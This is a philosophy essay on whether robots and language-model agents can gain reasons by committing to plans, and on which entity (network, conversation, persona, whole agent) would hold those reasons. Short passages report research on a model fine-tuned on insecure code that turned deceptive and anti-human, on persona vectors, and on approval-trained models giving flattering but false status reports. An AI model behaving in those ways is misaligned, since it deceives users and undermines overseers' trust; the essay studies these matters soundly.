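Laitinen and Sahlgren take a similar position. They say that robots have neither a will nor personal autonomy that others should respect, so a robot may end up doing one thing rather than another without creating any reason. They mostly assert this, and someone who thinks that Gilbert decides would ask what he lacks. Their argument about designers is more detailed. If a designer programs the robot always to prefer quiet routes, it has no hard choice between the quiet route and the quick one, because its settings make the quiet one better. It is also unclear whether the designer has committed on anyone's behalf. Laitinen and Sahlgren compare her to the builder of a faulty voting machine, who has power over the result but hasn't cast anybody's vote.

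The user could make the choice, but then the robot has to stop and ask. Chang recommends something like this in *Human in the Loop!*, where she proposes designing machines to recognise hard choices so that people can supply the missing input. On her view, a machine may flip a coin when it is uncertain which option is better or when it can't compare them, but never simply because they are on a par. Laitinen and Sahlgren point out that robots that phone their users are less autonomous, and they think it worth considering whether a robot could treat both options as good enough and pick one at random. Picking at random seems sensible for a choice between two delivery routes, but much less attractive if the machine is choosing someone's career.

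### Velleman's answer

Velleman's account makes it much easier for a machine to gain a reason by committing, since it requires no special act of will. The robot's record that it has settled on the hill road is one of the states that would explain why it went that way. Taking the hill road therefore makes more sense than it did before, which on Velleman's view gives the robot some reason to take it.

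The bootstrapping objection seems to rule this out, since the same reasoning would also give the man who has resolved to cut off his thumb some reason to do it. Velleman can reply that other facts usually matter more. The robot also has the goal of delivering quickly, so once it notices that it picked the slower road, switching makes better sense than carrying on. Most people want to keep their thumbs, which would likewise make the amputation very hard to understand. But Velleman can't say that the resolution counts for nothing, because it helps to explain the act. Anyone who is sure that it counts for nothing has another case, like the gambler's bet, in which a fact explains an act without favouring it.

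Chang considers whether Velleman's idea of a self-fulfilling belief could explain the kind of commitment she describes. If it could, you would have a reason to give Harry a kidney because you believed you had that reason, and you would believe it because believing it made it true. She finds this odd, though she allows that self-fulfilling beliefs may explain intentions. The two cases do seem different, because a belief that one will take the hill road can make itself true by starting the wheels, but it is hard to see how a belief that one *has a reason* to take it could make itself true.

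### Plans, announcements and promises

So far the robot has kept its plan to itself. It might also tell the customer about it, or give her its word.

| | What the robot does | What else has to happen | What may result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private plan | Stores "hill road" in its memory | Nothing | A demand for coherence, which it owes to nobody |
| Announcement | Tells the customer that it will come by the hill road | She relies on this | A reason not to change course without telling her |
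| Promise | Gives the customer its word that it will come that way | She accepts it | An obligation to her, from which she can release it |

Some philosophers think a private plan can do more than this. Sun, in *The Normative Power of Resolutions*, argues that making a resolution gives someone a reason much like the one a promise creates. This would explain why it can be rational to keep a resolution even after temptation has changed one's preferences or judgement. Gilbert might resolve to finish a delivery before recharging, for example, while his battery subroutine keeps raising its bid to recharge. However, Connie Rosati, whom Chang cites, distinguishes breaking a promise to oneself to stop smoking from changing one's mind about whether to hold oneself to it. A program that simply deletes a goal when a stronger one arrives does neither of these things.

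An announcement can matter even without such inner complexity. Suppose the customer hears that the robot is coming by the hill road and goes to wait at her back gate. If the robot then switches to the canal path, she will miss it. This gives the robot's owner a reason to keep the robot on the hill road or to warn her. The robot has this reason too only if considerations can favour an act by the robot itself. The customer also needs some ground for relying on the announcement, and she has little if such robots often abandon their announced plans.

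Promises require what Chang calls uptake. Someone alone in her living room can commit herself to Brad Pitt, but she can't promise him anything unless he is in some way aware of it. A robot can easily meet this requirement, since its customer can hear and accept its words. Whether the robot is bound depends on how promises bind. Chang's *Do We Have Normative Powers?* defines normative powers as capacities to create reasons by willing or by say-so. If promising requires authority over oneself, as Laitinen and Sahlgren think, robots can't do it. Chang thinks that a promise, unlike an inner commitment, meets the condition of a principle that already holds: if you promise to do something, you have a reason to do it. On this view, a robot would not need the power to create reasons, but the principle would have to apply to it.

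In practice the customer will hold the delivery company to the promise. The company can make promises through a robot as it can through a letter, and it can apologise or refund her money if the parcel is late. The robot might also make promises to its owner, but this would add little, because the owner can already instruct it or change its program. And promising can't make a machine capable of having reasons, because the principle about keeping promises applies only to those who can already have reasons, and so not to a parrot that has learned to say "I promise".

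## The aim that is said to make something an agent

Velleman thinks a being becomes an agent, and so becomes subject to reasons, by aiming to do what makes sense to it. He thinks this aim explains why a person who says "I promise" usually gains a reason to do something, while a parrot that has learned to say it does not. He argued towards this view in "What Happens When Someone Acts?" (1992), where he asks what an agent adds to the motives that move her, and "The Possibility of Practical Reason" (1996), where he compares action with belief.

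### Looking for the agent among her motives

On Davidson's account, an action is behaviour that a desire and a belief cause in the right way. Velleman thinks this leaves out the agent. He describes a man who meets an old friend to settle a minor disagreement and answers him so sharply that they part in anger. The man later realises that his grievances had produced a resolve to end the friendship, which made his replies sharper without his noticing. His own attitudes caused the break, but he seems to have had no say in it.

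Some philosophers, such as Roderick Chisholm, respond that a person can cause things directly, in a way that no account of her mental states could capture. Velleman wants an explanation that fits with natural science, so he looks for a mental state that plays the agent's role. *Agency and Alienation* quotes his description of the problem, "finding an agent at work amid the workings of the mind", but rejects the search for such a state and holds that we should instead recognise the agent's place in the world she inhabits. Anyone who agrees will doubt that engineers could make an agent by adding the right component to a machine.

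Harry Frankfurt had already proposed a candidate, the second-order desire, which is a desire about one's own desires. An addict, for example, may want a drug and also want that desire not to move him. Frankfurt held that a person identifies with a motive when he has a second-order desire to act on it. In Ward's more ordinary example, he wants to go back to sleep when his alarm rings, but he also wants to get up and go for a run, and he would prefer to act on the second desire. If he presses the snooze button for the third time, his act expresses his will poorly.

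However, Ward admits that on most mornings he also endorses the desire to sleep, and is mildly ashamed of doing so. Depression or drink could produce an endorsement as easily as a desire. A third-order desire would be no better, because it too could simply happen to him. Gary Watson, who raised this problem for Frankfurt, suggested that people identify with the desires that fit their values. Velleman replies that people can be alienated from their values as well. For example, someone may still judge every idle afternoon by the standards of a strict upbringing that she rejected long ago.

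### The motive that drives reflection

Velleman infers from these failures that stepping back from one's motives and taking sides among them is the agent's role. His argument then runs as follows:

1. In a full-blooded action, the agent contributes something besides the motives that she acts on.
2. She contributes by reviewing those motives and adding her weight to some of them.
3. If her contribution consists in the workings of her mental states, one of those states must play this role.
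4. A state that she can review and reject can't play it, because she would be the one reviewing and the state would be what she reviewed.
5. She can review and reject any ordinary desire, any second-order desire and any value.
6. She can't reject the motive that drives the reviewing.
7. That motive is the desire to act in accordance with reasons.
8. So when this desire adds its force to another motive, the agent herself has contributed to what happens.

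To support the claim that nobody can reject this motive, Ward imagines someone who decides that her desire to act reasonably is bad and resolves not to let it move her. In carrying out that resolution, she would be trying to do what she thinks she has most reason to do, so she would still be acting on the desire. She might instead have a surgeon remove the desire. The creature that woke up could still consider which of its motives was best, but its conclusions would have no systematic effect on what it did. Ward thinks the agent who chose the operation would no longer exist.

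Acting "in accordance with reasons" could mean doing what one has *most* reason to do or acting for *some* reason, and both readings raise a difficulty for Velleman. Suppose Anna knows that she should leave a party but stays for another drink because she is enjoying herself. She is still an agent, because she stays for a reason, so an agent doesn't have to do what she has most reason to do. But a desire to act for some reason can't settle whether she stays or leaves, because there is a reason for each. Velleman needs a single desire that no agent can lack and that also favours one act over another. He could answer that the desire always favours the better-supported act but is sometimes outweighed, as Gilbert's announcement loses to a much higher bid. Anna would then be acting less than fully when she stays. This fits his method, because he sets out to explain action at its fullest and allows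 that people also use the word "action" for imperfect cases.

Velleman holds that reasons are considerations in light of which an act makes sense, so the desire to act in accordance with reasons amounts to a desire to act intelligibly. An agent can have this desire without having the concept of a reason, because the desire only has to move her towards acts that make sense.

### The parallel with belief

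The 1992 argument identifies a motive by its function. In 1996, Velleman tried to show why anything that acts must have an aim of this kind, starting with an analogy to games. Nobody can play a game whose only rule is that the object is to win. "Winning" means achieving the object of the game, so the rules must also specify what counts as winning, such as checkmate. Likewise, saying that practical reasoning aims at the right thing to do, or at what there is reason to do, is uninformative until someone specifies what makes an act right or what makes something a reason.

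For belief, Velleman thinks the further description is easy to find. A person can accept that there is milk in the fridge by assuming it for the sake of argument, imagining it in a daydream, or believing it. According to Velleman, to believe it she must accept it with the aim of accepting it if and only if it is true. This explains why evidence gives people reasons for belief, since evidence indicates what would achieve that aim. Someone who accepts the claim about the milk with no concern for its truth is only imagining or assuming it, rather than believing it badly.

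A believer need not have consciously adopted the aim of accepting what is true. The aim can belong to her cognitive faculties, if they work to keep what she accepts in line with the facts. She can even be indifferent, at another level, to whether her beliefs are true. Velleman compares her with someone who plays chess against a sensitive eight-year-old and hopes to lose. To lose, he has to keep playing, so he must still pursue checkmate, however half-heartedly. If he moves the pieces at random, the child will say that he isn't playing any more.

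To find the corresponding aim of action, Velleman compares two ways of catching a glass. In one case, a child knocks it off the table and your hand shoots out before you realise what is happening. In the other, an older child says "Here, catch!" and throws it to you. Your hand has the same goal in both cases, so having a goal isn't enough to make something an action. Velleman thinks the reflex lacks conscious control, by which he means more than the coordination of hand and eye. When you catch the glass intentionally, you move because you have already accepted that you will. He also rejects the ancient view that every action aims at the good, because he thinks people can do what they regard as bad.

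The aim is conscious control. A tendency towards it first holds you back from acting on your desire to save the glass. Once you accept that you will reach for the glass, the same tendency adds to that desire, because you now expect yourself to reach. The thoughts that you want to save the glass and that reaching would save it are reasons because they give you a description under which you can knowingly reach. In his later work, Velleman calls the aim self-understanding and treats whatever would help you achieve it as a reason.

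He admits that his remarks about autonomy are "merely suggestive at best", and the parallel between belief and action is weaker on the action side. Most people would agree that a false belief has gone wrong, but far fewer would say the same of an act that its agent can't make sense of.

In a footnote, Velleman says that even a robot can control whether its hand moves, but that only an autonomous agent can control whether he moves his hand *out of a desire to save a glass*. A robot arm that tracks a falling glass with a camera has only the first kind of control. To meet Velleman's standard, it would also have to represent the motive behind the movement, and this representation would have to help determine whether the motive moves the arm. Velleman calls this control *conscious*, but he explains it in terms of knowledge that guides behaviour, and he treats Gilbert as an agent without claiming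 that Gilbert has experiences.

### Korsgaard on becoming one agent

Korsgaard also derives the standards of practical reason from what it takes to act, but she starts from the unity of the agent. In *Self-Constitution* (2009), she argues that a movement is a person's action only if it comes from the person as a whole, and not from some force at work in her. She borrows the comparison between a soul and a city from Plato's *Republic*. A country goes to war only when its government decides to by the procedures in its constitution, so it hasn't gone to war if a few soldiers raid a neighbour on their own initiative. A person, too, needs something like a constitution before anything can count as her decision.

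Korsgaard thinks the principles of practical reason provide the aim that makes something an agent. Suppose someone decides to write a letter but stops whenever another desire distracts her. Nothing in her behaviour then distinguishes her from a succession of desires. She exists as an agent separate from those desires only if she holds herself to taking the means to her end. Korsgaard argues that she must also choose on a principle that covers similar cases, since otherwise her strongest desire would determine what she does, and she would not be choosing. On this view, people make themselves into agents by following these principles, which Korsgaard calls self-constitution.

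Korsgaard argues that an agent need not already exist in order to make itself an agent. An animal likewise makes itself into what it is by eating and growing, and no finished animal comes first. Her view also allows for bad actions. Sheltering people is what makes something a house, so a house with a leaking roof is still a house, though a poor one. Similarly, an action that unifies its agent badly is a defective action.

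Velleman denies that inner conflict is the basic problem, because animals have conflicting motives too. He thinks agency characteristically fails when agents are false to themselves, which only rational agents can be. In the symposium by Clark and colleagues, Schapiro suggests that this may be unfair to Plato. Plato wanted whatever a person does to carry her authority as a whole agent, as well as an end to conflict. Animals may not need that authority, so Velleman's point about them doesn't refute Korsgaard.

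Velleman and Korsgaard would require different things of a machine. Suppose Gilbert is in a hall, bidding 5 for the closet and 4 for the library, and the bids swap every few seconds, so that he rolls back and forth. On Velleman's view, Gilbert needs a record of his competing motives, a mechanism that keeps him still until he has settled on a description of what he is about to do, and some extra motivation to act on the description that makes the most sense. On Korsgaard's view, he needs a rule for settling such contests that he will also apply next time, and he must follow it because he has adopted it as his own. A programmer could easily make Gilbert finish every trip he starts, which would unify his behaviour, but Gilbert would not have chosen the rule. Korsgaard thinks animals act even though instinct supplies their principles, so a machine with fixed rules might resemble an animal. But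 she also holds that an animal's activity maintains it as the kind of thing it is, and most machines do very little to maintain themselves.

### The shmagent

In "Agency, Shmagency" (2006), David Enoch argues that even if Velleman or Korsgaard is right about what agents must aim at, that aim gives people reasons only if they already have a reason to be agents, and the aim itself can't supply that reason. In the same way, a chess player has reason to pursue checkmate only if he has reason to play chess. Enoch imagines a shmagent, which does everything an agent does but lacks the aim that makes something an agent. If you tell a shmagent that its behaviour doesn't count as action, it can answer that it is content with shmaction.

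Velleman is vulnerable here because he draws a parallel between action and belief. He says it is an entirely open question whether to care about the truth on a given topic, and so whether to be subject to reasons for belief about it. If action is like belief, whether to be an agent should also be an open question.

Defenders reply that although people can stop forming beliefs about a topic, they can't stop being agents and then consider whether to start again. Luca Ferrero, in "Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency" (2009), points out that people take up and give up every other enterprise, such as chess, by exercising agency. Someone who asks whether to be an agent is also exercising agency, because she is weighing considerations about what to do. Matthew Silverstein, in "The Shmagency Question" (2015), stresses that someone who asks "Why should I be an agent?" is asking for a reason.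 If the aim of action determines what counts as a reason, nothing outside agency could answer her question. Velleman replied along similar lines in *How We Get Along*.

Enoch objects that someone who found himself in a chess game he couldn't leave might still have no reason to care about winning. But chess is a poor comparison, because he can wonder about the game without making a move, whereas nobody can wonder what to do without exercising agency. Logic is a better comparison, because any argument against it has to use it. People disagree about whether this justifies logic or only protects it from one kind of attack, and the same disagreement arises about agency. The reply shows that Velleman's opponent can't demand a reason from outside agency, but not that the aim is worth having. A review of *How We Get Along* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews adds that if it is puzzling how a natural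 world can contain normative standards, finding such standards in psychology makes the puzzle worse.

Enoch's objection threatens only part of what Velleman says about machines. Even if the aim has no authority, a robot that has it might still act in the light of considerations, and so have motivating reasons. But Velleman would not have shown that those considerations really favour what the robot does.

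### One aim or a separate aim for each act

Clark accepts Velleman's account of action for the sake of argument and asks whether it implies that all agents share an aim. Everyone who searches for something must want to find that thing, as someone looking for her keys wants to find her keys, but it doesn't follow that all searchers share a general desire to find things. Similarly, when Clark makes shrimp Alfredo, he may aim to make sense in how he cooks it without having a general aim to make sense in whatever he does. If so, no single aim belongs to every agent, and Velleman can't derive reasons that apply to agents as such.

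Velleman answers that an agent choosing between cooking and going out doesn't yet have any aim concerning shrimp. She wants to do whichever makes more sense, and this wish can't be specific to an act she hasn't chosen. He also thinks searching is a misleading comparison. Nobody aims to find a thing until they start looking for it, but as soon as someone considers doing something, she aims to do it only if it makes sense. He regards this aim as a general desire to understand the world, applied to oneself.

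The point about choice is good, but Clark could reply that each choice has its own aim of picking the more intelligible of the particular options available. In human beings, one general desire probably explains all such aims, since people seek to understand many things, but this may not be true of software. A company could program a delivery robot to check for intelligibility when it plans routes but not when it answers customers. The robot would then meet Velleman's standard only when choosing a route.

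### An aim that someone can switch off

An engineer can remove an aim from a machine as easily as she installed it. If she sets the amount that Gilbert's announcements add to a bid to zero, he still fetches batteries, delivers books and tells a story about what he does, but he has become something like Enoch's shmagent. If she sets it just above zero, his announcements can settle only very close contests between bids. The idea that every agent must have this aim suggests a sharp line between agents and everything else, but the engineer can adjust the aim's influence by degrees.

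As Clark notes, Velleman distinguishes two senses in which the aim is inescapable. It is constitutively inescapable because nothing can lack it and be an agent. It is naturally inescapable for human beings because they can't help trying to understand themselves, except temporarily, when they are asleep, daydreaming or absorbed in something. The constitutive claim also applies to Gilbert. The engineer can stop him from being an agent, just as Ward's surgeon could stop a human being from being one, but this doesn't weaken the claim. The natural claim fails for Gilbert, since nothing in his make-up restores the aim once somebody has removed it.

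Suppose that Gilbert can change the setting himself and wonders whether to reduce it to zero. The aim guides him while he wonders, because he is asking whether the change would make sense, so Ferrero's point holds for him. But he may conclude that the change makes sense, perhaps because deliberating drains his batteries, and make it. The aim would then have guided his deliberation until he got rid of it. Afterwards, on Velleman's view, he would have no reasons at all, and so no reason to restore the aim.

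Clark suggests that Velleman could fall back on the natural claim and base objective reasons on a drive that all human beings share. Machines would then have such reasons only if their builders gave them a similar drive. The builders can ask Enoch's question as a practical one, and they may have ordinary reasons to build an agent rather than a shmagent. For instance, customers may find an intelligible robot easier to deal with. But those are the builders' reasons, and they don't show that the aim has any authority over the robot. Some philosophers would add a separate objection, that an aim under somebody else's control isn't the robot's own.

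### Whether engineers could build the drive

Ward doubts that anyone knows how to build a general drive to act reasonably, but he doesn't think this refutes Velleman's description of a mature agent. Ward can't state the statistical rules for betting well at poker, but he may still be trying to follow them when he plays. He argues that Velleman describes the finished agent without explaining how to make one out of simpler parts.

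Part of the answer was already in Velleman's 1996 paper. If belief can aim at truth because of how cognitive mechanisms regulate it, then action can aim at intelligibility because of how other mechanisms regulate behaviour. To give a system this aim, engineers would need to make it restrain its motives until it has an account of what it is about to do, and then favour the motive that fits the best account. They wouldn't need to add a separate part called "the drive".

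Language models make it possible to sketch such a system:

1. Several programs, each with its own goal, propose acts and bid for control.
2. A controller blocks all of them for the moment.
3. A language model receives a record of the robot's goals, plans and circumstances, and writes the explanation that the robot could give of each proposed act.
4. Another model scores how well each explanation fits the record.
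5. The controller adds points to the bid with the best explanation and releases the winner.

Engineers could build this with existing methods, so Ward's comparison with adding an immaterial soul now seems too strong. It is less certain that the result would amount to a drive to act reasonably. A fluent model can write a plausible explanation for almost any proposal, and if all the scores are high, they will hardly affect what the robot does. The check also covers only the proposals that reach it, like the company's check on routes.

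The claim that nobody can step back from the motive that drives reflection also faces a problem in software, where a programmer can always add another program to review the scores. If that program also assesses what makes sense, Velleman can say that it is more of the same motive. If it overrules the scores whenever an act would cost too much, the robot is ultimately governed by the aim of saving money rather than the aim Velleman describes.

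Developers may not be able to tell which aim their system has. They often train language models by rewarding the answers that human raters, or other models, prefer. A model that came to aim at what makes sense and one that came to aim at approval would behave alike in most of their training, because raters usually approve of sensible acts. They would differ when the sensible act is not the one that would win approval, for example when a customer would be delighted to hear that her parcel is on its way but the robot's record shows it is still in the depot.

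## Author and character: which thing would have the reasons

An aim or a reason has to belong to something. Gilbert seems to raise no difficulty here, since he has one set of wheels, one narrative module and one story. But a chatbot's trained network may be taking part in thousands of conversations at once, writing in each as a helpful assistant that calls itself "I". If one of them contains the sentence "I will book the afternoon train", it isn't obvious what "I" refers to, or what would have a reason to book.

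### A character who is invented and real

Dennett thinks people wrongly assume that the hero of their life story is also its author. He writes that if his autobiography began "Call me Dan", the name would refer to a character that his brain had made up. In *The Self as Narrator*, Velleman accepts that people make up their heroes, but he calls an autobiography "both fictive and true" because the author's representation of the hero helps to control what the author does. The author therefore really does the things he makes up.

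Velleman compares a self-narrator to an improvising actor. An actor who improvises a theft takes a watch because the scene needs it, not because he wants one. A self-narrator also improvises his part, but he gives it motives he really has.

Dennett and Velleman both discuss Sybil, a patient who seemed to have many personalities and became the subject of a 1973 book. Dennett reports a sceptical explanation he heard from psychotherapists. On this view, Sybil was a kind of novel-writing machine who met a therapist eager for more chapters, and together they produced new characters. Dennett adds that she "engaged the world with these new selves". Velleman takes this to mean that she acted out the characters, so that invented people affected what a real woman did.

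Suppose one of these characters hates crowds, and Sybil turns down an invitation while playing that character. Dennett can say that the hatred belongs to a fictional person. Velleman's comparison with the actor suggests asking whether Sybil herself dislikes crowds at that moment and stays at home partly for that reason. If so, the reason is hers, even though she and her therapist made up the character. If she feels nothing about crowds and is only playing the part, she is like the actor with the watch.

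### What "the self" names

In the introduction to *Self to Self*, his 2006 collection, Velleman warns that the word "self" names no single entity. It expresses a way in which parts or aspects of a person appear to that person's own mind. It can refer to someone's self-image, to what stays the same in her over the years, or to what makes her autonomous. *The Self as Narrator* uses "the self" first for the hero of the story, then for the representation that guides behaviour, and finally for the narrator, which in Gilbert is the narrative module. "Gilbert" names the robot, which *has* a self in the form of that module. So on Velleman's view the reasons belong to the whole robot, and the module is the part that weighs them.

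Rea (2022), in *The Metaphysics of the Narrative Self*, also distinguishes selves from the person who acts. He holds that selves are characters in the stories people tell about themselves and one another. His example is Frank, an alcoholic who sees himself as reliable and in control, while his friends and colleagues see the opposite. Frank the person acts and has experiences, whichever story is more accurate. If he drinks before a meeting because he craves a drink, the craving motivated him, even if in his own story he drank only for the good company.

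Velleman distinguishes governing oneself from remaining the same person over time, but the two are hard to separate in practice. To give a talk in March, someone has to remember in January that she agreed to it, book a flight and keep the week free. She can govern herself over those months only if memory and intention connect them, and those connections are also a large part of what makes her the same person.

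Velleman also hopes that his account of reasons can lead to moral reasons of the kind Kant described. He relies on "bare personhood", roughly the status of being a person, which everyone shares. It is doubtful that this idea is enough to establish such reasons. Gilbert might recognise that he and the librarian are two agents among many, and so expect her to do what makes sense to her, but it doesn't follow that her interests count in favour of anything he does.

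### Whether a story can supply its own hero

Hiller, in *Why Narratives Can't Create Selves*, argues that if people don't already have unified selves, telling stories can't give them any. He imagines a novel about Eve, who grows up on a farm, studies in a city and travels abroad. Halfway through, the reader learns that "Eve" was the name of two different women all along. In another book, an afterword reveals that each chapter about "Derek" concerned a different man. Nothing in the chapters determined that there was one Derek. Hiller thinks readers or authors supply the unity, so it can't come from the story.

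He adds an argument based on an observation by the philosopher David Lewis. Conan Doyle never says how many nostrils Sherlock Holmes has, but readers may assume he has two, because people normally do. If real people are as disunified as Dennett believes, readers should assume that the heroes of life stories are disunified too.

This is a strong objection to Dennett's view, which is Hiller's target. It is weaker against Velleman's, because Gilbert's unity doesn't come from the text. Suppose two robots took turns writing one log and both signed it "Gilbert". Someone reading the log couldn't tell, but an engineer could by checking which robot's wheels responded to each entry. Readers of a chatbot transcript can miss the same kind of change, since a company can switch to another model halfway through a conversation while the "I" in the text continues.

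The word "I" is no better evidence. Ismael and Pollock, in *So You Think You Exist?*, argue that a robot needs such a word to plan in an unpredictable world. In an example they adapt from John Perry, a man with amnesia reads his own complete biography in a library and feels sorry for its subject. He can't learn from the book's descriptions alone that *he* is that man. But they also argue that a robot's planning would work equally well whether or not its "I" referred to anything. Rea objects to Ismael's later view that the self is merely the grammatical subject of an inner voice, because a grammatical subject can't attend to anything or have experiences. It presumably can't weigh considerations either, so we need to look for something that can.

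### The network and the conversation

Velleman's theory applies only if a past narration can constrain what the candidate does next and behaviour can confirm that narration.

| Candidate | Past narration that can constrain it | Behaviour that can bear it out |
|---|---|---|
| The trained network | None, because a plan in one conversation leaves the network unchanged | Everything that all its conversations produce |
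| One running conversation | Its transcript, and internal traces of earlier words | More text, and actions if it has tools |
| The character, in one conversation | The same transcript and traces | The text and actions produced while the character lasts |
| The character, across all conversations | None that they share | Many separate acts, which may conflict |
| The whole agent | Transcripts, notes and task lists that outlast a conversation | Messages, bookings, changes to files |

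The trained network is a fixed set of numbers and a procedure for computing with them. According to *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), the philosopher David Chalmers doesn't think people talk to the network itself, because it is an abstract object, doesn't change during a conversation, and produces very different behaviour in different conversations. A particular computer is no better a candidate, because successive replies in one conversation may come from computers in New York, Texas and California, and a single chip can serve many conversations at once.

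Someone might still suspect that a hidden author produces all the characters. *One reason why we might be especially uncertain about AI* quotes the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who imagines that ten such hidden subjects might together produce one user's "friend" while producing millions of characters for other people. Such a subject would be writing a great many stories at once, and no single story would govern what it did. Velleman's argument would therefore give us no grounds for saying that it had any character's reasons.

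Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, favours "virtual entities" that belong to a conversation and its memory. He calls them quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, which leaves open whether they have minds in the full sense. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* reports that he compares them to a website's shopping cart, which many machines around the world implement together. They are not fictional like Frodo, who can't respond to anyone. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that this approach concentrates on mechanics and leaves out phenomenology, or what experience is like. That omission matters less here, because Velleman's account of deciding also leaves out consciousness.

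Birch thinks no single partner persists through a conversation, because only the transcript and the similarity of the networks connect one step with the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the network also keeps internal results for each earlier word and uses them to produce the next. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model, the prediction at the 101st word or part of a word draws on 64,000 such links. These links can carry something like a plan. When researchers asked the model Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", they found a representation of "rabbit" in the network before it had written any of the new line. If another model took over after the words "His hunger", it would receive the words without the plan and might finish the line differently. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that a change of model brings a new mind into the conversation, whereas Chalmers thinks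 the same entity can continue.

Velleman's theory makes this break less serious for *announced* plans. If the old model had written "I will end the next line with 'rabbit'", the new one could read the sentence and carry it out. Similarly, a novelist who finishes a dead colleague's book has to fit her chapters to his. But she is a second author, so a story can continue even when a different agent is writing it.

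### The character

Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed in 2023 that people should think of chatbots as playing roles. A model can produce the words of a doctor, a villain or a helpful assistant, depending on the conversation. *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory 2023) likewise explains people's dealings with chatbots as make-believe. On these views, "I will book the afternoon train" is a character's line. An actor saying that line on stage gives nobody a reason to book a train, and the chatbot would be in the same position as Dennett's original robot.

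Shanahan doesn't think this settles whose words a language model produces. In an appendix to *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025), he answers readers who deny that a model can have words of its own. He says it is then unclear whose they are, because Google searches found no source for many of the more striking phrases. This shows the phrases were new, but a program that combined dictionary words at random would also produce new phrases.

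*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) argues for treating such characters as real. Two people playing Dungeons & Dragons sustain their characters by each working out what the other's character thinks and wants. The paper argues that a user and a language model do something similar, so that the character emerges from their conversation. This resembles the sceptical account of Sybil and her therapist. It also means the model is only one of the character's authors, and the user may supply the motives.

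Experiments on personas, the stable characters that models adopt, suggest that some are more than roles a model plays. In one study that Beckmann and Butlin describe, researchers further trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. The model then gave violent, deceptive or anti-human answers to half of the test questions, which had nothing to do with code, while a model trained on secure code gave no such answers. Later work traced the change to "persona vectors", patterns of internal activity that shift a model's behaviour on almost every subject. Strengthening the relevant pattern produced the bad behaviour, and weakening the pattern suppressed it.

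Gilg and colleagues found a pattern that tracks how much a model prefers a task. When the model is its usual assistant, the pattern is strong for creative writing and weak for writing a phishing email, but under an "evil" persona it becomes strong for phishing. An actor who plays a thief keeps his own dislike of stealing, whereas here the measured preference changed with the role. If the model has no preferences beneath the persona's, only the persona's motives could give it what Williams called internal reasons. But one measured pattern can't show that it has none, and many roles leave the assistant's preferences in place. For example, a helpful assistant that is only playing Voldemort still refuses harmful requests.

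Beckmann and Butlin also ran a small experiment on how a character persists. In a long conversation, the model Qwen 3 32B had drifted into claiming to be conscious. They left the text unchanged but shifted the internal traces of the model's own earlier words back towards the usual assistant. They then asked "who are you?" ten times. Without the shift, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, and with it, a "language model" every time. So the next line depends on more than the text of the story, at least in this one model and conversation.

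If a model has a mind, that mind might be the stretch of one conversation in which a persona is active, so that a change of persona brings a new mind. Or it might be whatever in the model produces that persona, wherever it appears, so that thousands of users are talking to one mind. The second view fits the fact that the same character traits return in every conversation. But nothing passes between conversations, so what the persona tells one user can't constrain what it does for another. On Velleman's theory, having the same traits in many conversations isn't enough to make one narrator.

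### The whole agent

A whole agent, with its memory and tools, is the closest match to Gilbert. The running conversation corresponds to Gilbert's narrative module and the tools to the wheels, while the notes and transcripts hold the story. If anything in the system has reasons on Velleman's theory, it is probably the whole agent.

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, doubt that these systems have a stable enough identity to be normal agents. They think we must be able to tell an agent from its surroundings, recognise it again later, and describe it without contradiction. This is difficult with a language model because it keeps no record from one exchange to the next unless a program supplies one, it may answer the same request in different ways, small changes of wording can greatly alter its behaviour, and it deals with the world only through text. They argue that adding a memory doesn't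 solve this, because the model receives the memory as more text, which it may ignore or contradict. Two agents can also share a network and part of a memory store, which makes it unclear whether there are really two.

Some of these features are harmless. Gilbert could also have made either of two announcements in the same situation, and Velleman counts that as freedom. It is much worse if an agent writes a plan on Monday and drops it on Tuesday because the customer phrased a reminder differently. The story would still be in memory, but it would not constrain anything. Perrier and Bennett want developers to measure how often such things happen, which seems right, since the frequency will differ between systems.

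*Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) reports a test of this kind on agents whose stored identity records included an identifier for their direct parent. The identifier appeared in all 48 answers to simple factual questions, but in only 1 of 48 self-portraits whose prompts did not ask for it. A stored fact may therefore never enter an agent's account of itself. This omission isn't a fault, since people seldom name their parents when they describe themselves, but it would be a fault to omit a promise that the agent was about to break.

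The boundary of a whole agent is also hard to draw. Ismael and Pollock describe a robot that sees through cameras in the corners of a room, thinks in a box on the ceiling and works with hands on little electric carts. They ask whether the box is part of the robot and, if it is, whether the power station that supplies it is too. They find no clear line. But Velleman's theory doesn't need an exact boundary, because it requires a record that guides some set of acts, and we can check whether a record does that without deciding whether the power station is part of the robot.

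### Two copies of one plan

Suppose an agent is looking for a hall for a customer's party. It compares two and writes in its memory, "I will book the Riverside Hall this afternoon and send the invitations tonight." An engineer then copies the agent, including its memory, and by mistake both copies run. Copy A books the Riverside Hall. A minute later copy B finds that it is taken, books the Town Hall instead and starts on the invitations.

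The copies could have parted even if they had received exactly the same information. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), also by Shanahan, describes the possible continuations of a text as a tree, in which picking one continuation commits the text to one branch. Programs usually pick partly at random. If a step has two possible continuations with probabilities of 60% and 40%, two copies that pick independently take the same one with probability

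0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52.

After five such steps, the chance that they have agreed every time is 0.52⁵, or about 4%.

One narrator wrote one plan before the copying. Afterwards both copies can say "I planned to book the Riverside Hall", and both had the same considerations in its favour. It is harder to say whom the original "I will" was about. Velleman notices a similar asymmetry in imaginary cases where one person splits into two. Both successors can look back on the earlier life as their own, but the earlier person can't look ahead to either successor's life in the same way.

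If all the assistant's conversations belong to one mind, that mind now believes both that the party is at the Riverside Hall and that it is at the Town Hall. Beckmann and Butlin think this is no stranger than a person believing different things at different times. But a person who changes her mind can usually remember what she thought before, whereas neither copy can access the other's beliefs. We could hardly call the single mind irrational for a contradiction that no part of it could notice. It seems better to say there are now two agents, each of which acted sensibly on the plan it inherited.

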